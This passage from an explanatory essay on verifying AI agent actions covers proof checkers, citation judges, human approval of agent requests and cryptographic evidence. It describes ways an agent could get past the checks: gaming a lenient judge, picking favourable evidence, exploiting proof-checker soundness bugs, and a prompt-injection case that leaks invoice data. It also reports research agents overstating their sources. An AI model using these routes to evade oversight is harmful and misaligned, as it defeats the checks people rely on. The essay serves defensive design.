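| Ask a person | A person approved the action as the screen described it | The agent sends many requests, or describes a bad one attractively |
| Use a measurable proxy | The hotel meets the stated criteria, such as a cot and an average review of 8 | The hotel buys a cot and some reviews |
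| Accept the recorded verdict of a fixed model | The agreed model gave this verdict on this evidence | The agent selects flattering photographs, or the hotel plants instructions in a review |
| Release the claim marked as unchecked | Readers can see that nothing has checked it | The agent moves its doubtful claims into the unchecked part, and readers ignore the label |

The last option works for advice but not for a booking, because labeling a claim doesn't recover money already spent. In the travel contract, the model's recorded verdict applies only to one hotel and one set of photographs and reviews. If the agent may choose the photographs, it can ask the model again with more favorable ones, so the contract should also specify where the evidence comes from.

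A proxy measure can stay stable while the quality it stands for gets worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested AI research agents on whether their links worked, whether the cited pages were relevant, and whether those pages supported the claims (factual accuracy). As the agents searched more, factual accuracy fell while the other two measures stayed stable. A gate that checked only for working, relevant links would not have detected the decline.

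The options also combine well. The gate can require proofs for the budget and the passport, use a proxy to remove hotels without a cot, and let the family choose from the three that remain. The family then makes one decision about a matter it understands and keeps most of the benefit of delegating the trip.

### Whether a passage supports a sentence

Research agents often claim that a source supports a statement. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but deciding whether the source supports the statement usually takes judgement. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that calls the Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, a finite sum. The report cites a textbook page that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums.

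Leung and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 624 citations from a report with many planted errors. On average, the judges rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest errors and almost all flat negations. But they rejected between 18 and 47 percent of the good citations, depending on the model. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but the researchers found no reliable difference in how well the two judged support.

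Only 18 percent of those citations supported their claims. In a report where nearly all citations do, most of these judges' rejections would be false alarms, as happens when reviewers check specifications that are rarely wrong.

Automated judges also disagree about which citations to flag. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five judges score the same AI-written answers. The judges rated from about 3 to 18 percent of citations as unsupported. When one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60 to 80 percent of the time.

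They propose a guard that turns an imperfect judge into one with a known detection rate. The judge scores each citation by how likely the passage is to support the claim. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations. The guard sorts these citations' scores from low to high and flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among them, so the guard has at least a 90 percent chance of catching it. Flagged sentences stay in the text, marked as unverified.

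The condition about resemblance is strong. When Goo and colleagues set the guard with easy examples, in which the passage came from the wrong part of a paper, it caught only 37 percent of a harder set of real claims that people had judged unsupported. A laboratory that uses the guard therefore needs labelled mistakes from its own agents. Even then, the guard only checks whether a passage supports a claim, and the passage itself may be wrong.

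Stricter procedures produce fewer answers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 300 real-world claims with fixed evidence. A single model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 correctly. In a stricter procedure, models proposed quotations for and against each claim, a program checked the quotations, and another model assessed them without knowing what they were supposed to show. This procedure reached a verdict on little more than half the claims, and 77 to 81 percent of those verdicts were correct. Using a larger model to assess the quotations didn't improve the results. When the team withheld the relevant evidence, the judges and the stricter procedure still reached verdicts on 7 to 14 percent of claims, perhaps partly from memory.

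A report's conclusion may overstate the evidence even if every citation is accurate. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of AI-written reports with all the documents each report cited. For every system and dataset, at least 22 percent of the conclusions were materially stronger than the documents warranted. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85 to 93 percent. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because models also did the scoring. But the problem is plausible, because a report can cite one favourable study accurately and leave out the limits that three others found.

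A judge's mistakes matter more once a developer uses its verdicts to train an agent. Leung and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit a lenient judge, while a harsh one may teach it to hedge or cite less.

### People who approve agent actions

Many systems ask the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers supervise the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check by a model blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

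Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the fall over the session is hard to explain without fatigue. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

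In an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these and allowed 94.1 percent of the actions the task required. Some of the extra actions were arguably welcome, and 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight.

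Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, each with the answer "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40 percent of the extra actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the extra actions they saw. Rules settle decisions in advance only if people choose "allow" or "never". Deriving rules from past approvals would also be a mistake, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out.

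Better screens seem to help. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request gives no sign of the problem.

Eighty volunteers judged such requests, each using one of four screens. Those shown a short description of the action approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those shown the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 percent. Those also shown the combined effect, for instance that the attachment contained data from the raw rows, approved 24.2 percent. The difference between the last two groups is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7 percent on the simplest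 screen to 85.8 percent on the most informative one, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. At 33 seconds per decision, an agent that makes 100 requests a day takes up 55 minutes of a reviewer's time.

### A thousand tasks

These losses add up. Suppose people give an agent 1,000 tasks and can write a specification for 60 percent of them. The agent finds proofs for 90 percent of those 600, so 540 run. If 2 percent of the specifications are wrong, about 11 of the runs meet their specifications but don't do what people wanted, and the other 529 do.

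A perfect prover would add 60 runs, of which about one would be wrong. Specifying another 100 tasks would add 90 runs, but these tasks are probably harder to specify. If 10 percent of the new specifications were wrong, 9 of the 90 runs would be wrong, nearly doubling the total number of wrong runs.

The department could instead send the 400 unspecified tasks to a reviewer. Suppose 20 of them are harmful and the reviewer performs as well as the volunteers did with the best screen. The reviewer then approves 326 of the 380 good tasks and about 5 of the 20 harmful ones. In total, 855 tasks end well and 16 end badly, and the reviewing takes almost four hours. The reviewer might do worse in practice, because half of the volunteers' cases were unsafe and people may pay less attention when only one in 20 is. Review may be worthwhile for meeting rooms but not for bank transfers, where a bad task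 does more harm.

### Measuring usefulness

A gate that refuses all 1,000 tasks has no violations. To prevent this from counting as success, an evaluation has to report at least the following:

- Tasks completed as intended, as a share of all tasks. In the example this is 52.9 percent, but dividing by the 540 runs would give 98 percent and hide the refusals.
- Harmful actions that ran, as a share of those the agent attempted.
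- Good actions that the gate refused, with the reason for each refusal.
- Claims that the system accepted on a judgement or released unchecked, listed separately from the proved ones.
- The delay, the computing cost, and the hours people spent on specifications and approvals.
- The same figures for the same agent without the gate.

The second and third figures have to appear together. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of an automated check that used a fast filter, then a slower review of whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Adding the review cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. If a report gives only one of these rates, the choice of rate determines which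 version looks better. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

The harm from a wrong refusal also varies. When this check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a mistake adds one retry. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. In the travel contract, a wrong refusal on the last day could leave the family without a trip.

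### Whether more claims will become provable

Language models now write proofs they could not write two years ago, and they translate requirements more accurately, so the share of tasks that people can specify and prove will probably keep growing. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

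Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that verifiability is a matter of degree and that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. On one legal benchmark, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent by November. Todd expects models to match experts at assessing philosophical arguments in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues, though he accepts that conceptual reasoning and a few other skills may be improving more slowly than average.

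The two accounts are compatible, since models can improve quickly at open-ended work while improving even faster at mathematics. Todd's evidence is good reason to expect improvement, but much of it comes from benchmarks, which only include tasks that someone has found a way to score. They probably leave out the tasks that are hardest to judge.

A gate also needs work that can be checked, however good the model is. If hotels began to sign statements about cots and stair gates, the gate could check part of "suits a family" against those statements. A model that chose hotels better than any travel agent would be a better judge to appoint, but the gate would still be relying on its judgment.

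## Testing the checker and the cryptography beneath it

Even a payment that needs no judgement depends on the program that checks its proof. If a bug in Lean's kernel makes it accept one false statement, a proposer can use that statement to "prove" that any payment fits the budget, because everything follows from a contradiction. Honest mistakes rarely trigger such a bug, but a proposer that tries whatever the checker might accept is more likely to, whether or not it intends to cheat.

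In 2026, people began using AI models to look for proofs of the statement "False", which show that a checker is unsound, and they found several.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Claude helped researchers find seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. Then in July, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean builds the proof and normally share the kernel's memory. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), only a metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this bug, and such programs already had more direct ways to cheat.

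Three days after that fix, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a more serious case, a file written with AI assistance that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have wondered for nearly a century whether the conjecture is true. Lean accepted Kumar's proof that it is false and reported no axioms, as did nanoda, a separately written checker.

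On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian quotes on the forum Tildes. The kernel had failed to check part of certain type definitions, in which one new type appears inside another.

Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, treats nanoda's acceptance as evidence that an independent check was not enough against this flaw. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Kumar's file exploited both a bug in Lean that nanoda did not share and a different bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed.

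Kumar, whose company uses a rival checker, was making a point. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* reports that reviewers, including Claude, could see that the proof was a cheat. Its author is betting that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. A false proof given to an invoice agent wouldn't have to survive such scrutiny, because nobody reads a proof that 1,900 is at most 2,000, whereas a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts experts within hours.

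### Three more routes to a contradiction

Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, expected more of this and told users that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs". By September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the faults and their fixes.

The first was in a cache. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes misses an equality, so it may confirm that a equals b and b equals c without confirming that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal and treated everything in a group as equal, so the result of a test depended on which tests had run before. A crafted file used this to define a type whose description disagreed with its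 rule for calculation.

The second was a skipped safeguard. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise, someone could take 0 from one proof and 1 from another and conclude that 0 = 1. When the kernel couldn't determine whether a certain expression was a statement, it should have rejected the file. Instead, it treated the expression as not being a statement and skipped the safeguard.

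The third was in Lean's runtime, which the kernel depends on. The runtime counts how many places use each object to determine when it can reuse that object's memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push an object's count past its maximum, and the runtime would reuse memory that the kernel was still using.

| Fault in Lean | Fixed in | nanoda | Other checkers |
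|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check of nested types | 4.32.2, July | Lacked the bug, but accepted Kumar's file through a bug of its own | – |
| Cache that depended on the order of questions | 4.34.0, September | Caught both known exploits | lean-inductive-models caught both |
| Skipped safeguard on proofs | 4.34.0, September | Accepted the false proof | lean4lean probably lacks the bug |
| Overflowing counter | 4.34.0, September | Unaffected, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Affects only kernels built on that runtime |

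All three September faults needed a deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith. They matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source, as it always does at a gate. People directed all these searches, so the cases are good evidence that models can find such faults but little evidence of how often an agent would look for one unprompted.

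A false proof can also get past Lean without any fault in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short file that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company found the fault in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The function's compiled version behaved differently from its definition in Lean's logic. Lean's tick marks therefore depended on other software as well as the kernel.

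### Making a false proof harder to pass

A small kernel leaves less room for mistakes, but Lean's has to handle complicated type definitions, and it uses caches and fast arithmetic to check large proofs in a reasonable time. Lean now requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results. The proof assistant Isabelle mostly reduces definitions of new types to simpler steps outside the kernel, so a mistake there should produce a failed proof rather than a false theorem. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges.

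Kumar's company uses a checker called Candle, which Kumar co-authored. Its developers proved that the program accepts only theorems that follow in its logic. Such a proof is the strongest protection against bugs in the code, though it still relies on the hardware and on whatever checked it. Candle also uses a different logic from Lean's, so it can't check Lean files directly.

Running the checker in its own process prevents a proposer's code from altering the checker's memory. The tool comparator, which tests a submitted solution against the recipient's own statement, was safe from Hulin's bug for this reason. Kumar's bug got past it, because that fault was in the kernel's logic and a clean copy of the kernel would repeat it. Rocq needs the same separation. A contributor to *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?* explains that the programs which help users build proofs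 don't have to be trusted unless they corrupt memory. Unfortunately, a user of Rocq can corrupt its memory. (Coq is Rocq's former name.)

A list of the axioms a proof depends on reveals when the proposer has assumed what it was supposed to prove. In Lean, the list also normally reveals when a proof relies on the result of compiled code, since this requires an extra axiom. But the list for the false disproof was empty. The list comes from the same system that accepted the proof, so an empty list is useful only if the kernel is sound.

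A second checker adds protection, but less than it would if the two failed independently. A proposer searching for an exploit needs only one file that both checkers accept. The second checker, nanoda, rejected the exploits of the cache fault, but it had the same mistake as the first checker in the case of the skipped safeguard. In Kumar's file, a single proof could trigger a different mistake in each checker.

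Checkers should therefore differ in as many respects as possible, including their authors, programming languages and methods. A gate that required Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all to accept a proof would probably have blocked all three September exploits. Nanoda would have caught the cache fault and the overflowing counter, and lean4lean would have caught the skipped safeguard. Lean4lean couldn't have replaced nanoda, because it is written in Lean and so probably shares Lean's runtime. The extra checks take time, and the gate will refuse some valid proofs because one of the checkers can't handle them.

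A payment gate can protect itself further by accepting fewer kinds of files. A proof that 700 + 1,200 is at most 2,000 doesn't need metaprograms or new types. If the gate supplies all the definitions and rejects any submission that adds one, it blocks the route Kumar used. An invoice agent can work under that restriction, although a mathematician couldn't.

When the developers fix a soundness bug, somebody has to recheck the old proofs, as Brossard recommends. This is possible only if the gate kept each proof, the exact statement it proved and the checker's version. Most honest proofs will pass again, although some may need a changed setting. Lean 4.34.0, for example, limits the whole numbers its kernel computes to 128 megabytes unless the user raises the limit. If an old proof fails, the department has to examine the payment that proof allowed, and may no longer be able to recover the money.

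### An equation that nobody wrote

The checker of a succinct proof can have a different kind of fault. It confirms that some numbers satisfy a list of equations, and if the developer forgot an equation, the numbers for a false claim may satisfy all the others.

In the budget proof, the equation b(b − 1) = 0 forces each of the unspent amount's eleven binary digits to be 0 or 1. Suppose the developer forgets this equation for the units digit, and a payment of 1,200 euros with a 150-euro fee leaves −50 euros. A dishonest prover can set the units digit to −50 and the other ten to 0. The digits then add up to −50 as required, so every remaining equation holds and the checker accepts a payment that exceeds the budget.

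Ordinary tests don't reveal this fault, because honest proofs still work. A developer has to try false claims, or use a solver to check whether the equations allow two different results for the same input. If they do, and the calculation should have only one result, an equation is missing.

The risk is greatest in a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, which proves that any given program ran correctly. Its equations have to describe every instruction of a processor, and a mistake in one instruction can affect every program that uses it. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the companies Nethermind and Succinct divided the work of verifying one such machine, SP1. Nethermind took on the arithmetic and logic instructions, and Succinct took on 10 instructions that control the order of steps and 11 that read or write memory. The foundation says they verified the soundness of certain instructions,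 which is less than the "correctness" of the machine. The verification also depends on Lean's kernel being correct, so a kernel bug could in principle hide a missing equation.

### Programs that can predict their own test

The Fiat–Shamir transformation, which uses a hash in place of the checker's random choice, has a subtler weakness. Cryptographers usually justify the transformation by treating the hash as a perfectly random function, but a real hash is a short public program, and any other program can include a copy of it.

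Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov turned this difference into an attack in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). They studied the *GKR protocol*, which applies sumcheck to a calculation layer by layer, as several proof systems for neural networks do. For every hash function, they constructed a calculation for which a prover can pass off a false result as true. The calculation computes the hash itself, so its values can fit the "random" point before the checker derives that point. Earlier counterexamples used protocols designed to fail, whereas GKR is used in practice.

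They also showed that any program can be rewritten so that it still gives the same output for every input, but the prover can "prove" any output. Testing a program's behaviour therefore can't establish that it is safe to use with such a proof system. Somebody has to inspect how the program calculates its results.

The attack's practical scope is limited because its most practical form requires the attacker to choose the calculation with the hash function in mind. A version without this requirement needs a much deeper calculation or further assumptions. The department is in little danger if it agrees on a standard network, because nobody would have a reason to build a copy of the hash function into one. It would be in more danger if the firm that sells the fraud scores could design the network freely and then write the proofs.

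One remedy is to choose a hash that takes more successive steps than the proof system allows in a calculation. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another in 2025, which adds a specially designed computational puzzle to the transformation with little overhead. They proved that it resists this family of attacks in an idealised model. The proof is good evidence for the repair, but it doesn't rule out attacks that the model fails to capture.

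### The statement of 5 December 2026

Even a perfect checker with a complete set of equations may depend on a mathematical problem that is easier to solve than anyone thought. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on weaknesses that each company had found separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet, so no software update can repair the affected algorithms. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

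The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Neither they nor the government has disclosed whether the findings break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued guidance listing algorithms to remove from the most sensitive government networks, but the list is a poor source of clues. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the guidance does not describe these algorithms as broken or weakened, and the agency hadn't approved any of them for such networks in the first place.

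Reports have sometimes confused these findings with a separate result that Anthropic published a few days earlier, a quantum algorithm for certain problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on the difficulty of such problems for lattices with extra algebraic structure. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods once the structured parts become extremely large, but the standards use parts of a fixed, small size. For these, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for an attack using the algorithm.

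CIRG expects others to improve the algorithm and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the post-quantum standards. NIST (2026) assessed the result and remains confident in the standards. So the withheld findings don't affect them, and the published one makes their long-term security slightly less certain but doesn't put today's signatures at risk.

Outsiders can't yet assess the withheld weaknesses. Some attacks are easy to verify once published. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that Claude had found an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system used. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the attack against a weaker version of HAWK for a few hours and see whether it recovers the key. No one can test a modest speed-up this way if the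 attack remains impractical. A Lean proof can help, but an expert still has to judge whether its theorem describes the attack properly.

### What each kind of evidence assumes

Even without knowing which algorithms are affected, a designer can prepare by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) gives the lattice problems behind the standards. The table combines these with the well-known foundations of the other methods.

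| Evidence | What must remain difficult | Could a large quantum computer forge it? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA signature | Factoring very large numbers | Yes |
| Elliptic-curve signature | Finding discrete logarithms on a curve | Yes |
| ML-DSA signature | Structured lattice problems (Module LWE) | No practical attack known |
| FN-DSA signature | Structured lattice problems (NTRU) | No practical attack known |
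| SLH-DSA signature | Attacking a hash function | No practical attack known |
| HMAC receipts, hash chains, Merkle trees | Attacking a hash function | No practical attack known |
| Succinct proof with KZG commitments | Problems on elliptic curves; attacking the hash behind the random points | Yes |
| Succinct proof with Merkle trees | Attacking a hash function | No practical attack known |
| Hardware attestation | Forging the manufacturer's signature | Depends on the signature scheme |
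| Formal proof | Nothing cryptographic | No |

The table covers only the mathematics, not the secrecy of KZG's setup number or physical attacks on attested hardware.

A formal proof would still be valid if every algorithm in the table failed, although the department would still need a signature to know that the 700 euros in the proof came from its accounting system. A weakness in elliptic curves wouldn't affect a log protected only by hashes, but it might affect the signatures that outsiders use to check the log's latest hash.

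### Replacing an algorithm

The usual advice is to combine signatures that rest on different assumptions. A supplier could sign each invoice with both an elliptic-curve key and an ML-DSA key. A forger then has to break both schemes if the gate requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if it accepts either. CIRG also encourages such combinations, along with systems whose parts are easy to replace.

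A department that wants to avoid lattices can use SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions. Its smallest signatures take about 7.9 kilobytes, compared with 2.4 kilobytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve scheme. The difference hardly matters to a department that receives a few hundred invoices a month, though it does matter to a website with millions of visitors.

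Suppliers will switch at different times, so for a while the gate has to accept old signatures from suppliers that have no new key. It should record when each supplier gets a new key and require both the old and new signatures from then on. The gate must also keep its own list of permitted algorithms, because if it accepted any algorithm specified in the invoice, a thief could specify the broken one.

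*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030. It will disallow them after 2035, with earlier deadlines for important federal systems, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027. Ryan warns people who already use the lattice standards that a rushed change of keys can itself cause a breach. Although this is no reason to stay with older algorithms, it favours testing each step of the move.

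Old evidence needs attention too. Suppose a supplier signed an invoice with an elliptic-curve key in 2026 and a court examines it in 2034. If someone has broken the scheme by then, the signature proves very little, because anyone could have produced it the day before and dated it 2026. The department can prevent this by having the old evidence signed again in good time:

1. It collects each invoice with its signature, the certificates behind the key, and a record that nobody had revoked them.
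2. It hashes each bundle and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree.
3. An independent time-stamping service signs the root and the date with a newer algorithm.
4. The department repeats the process before the newer algorithm or the hash function becomes weak.

In 2034, the court first checks the newer signature, which shows that the bundle existed on the stated date. It then checks the supplier's signature, which is good evidence if nobody could forge such a signature by that date. One new signature can cover 10,000 invoices, and each invoice needs only 14 hashes to connect it to the root. If the hash function is failing, the department must hash the original files again with a new function, because signing the old hashes again would also cover any forged file that shares a hash with a real one.

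The date has to come before the first forgery, not before the first public announcement. The department can't work out a safe deadline because the two companies have not disclosed when they made their discoveries, and somebody else may have made them earlier. The department should start with the evidence it would most need in a dispute.

Proofs of computation take more work to replace. The firm behind the fraud score has to commit to its model again under a new scheme, and an auditor with access to the model has to confirm that both commitments contain the same parameters. Old proofs can be time-stamped like invoices, or the firm can produce new ones if it kept the inputs. Hardware may be the hardest part to change. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA asks organisations in its guidance to identify equipment they can't update. If a chip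 can sign its attestations only with an algorithm that later fails, the department will have to replace the chip or ask for another kind of evidence.
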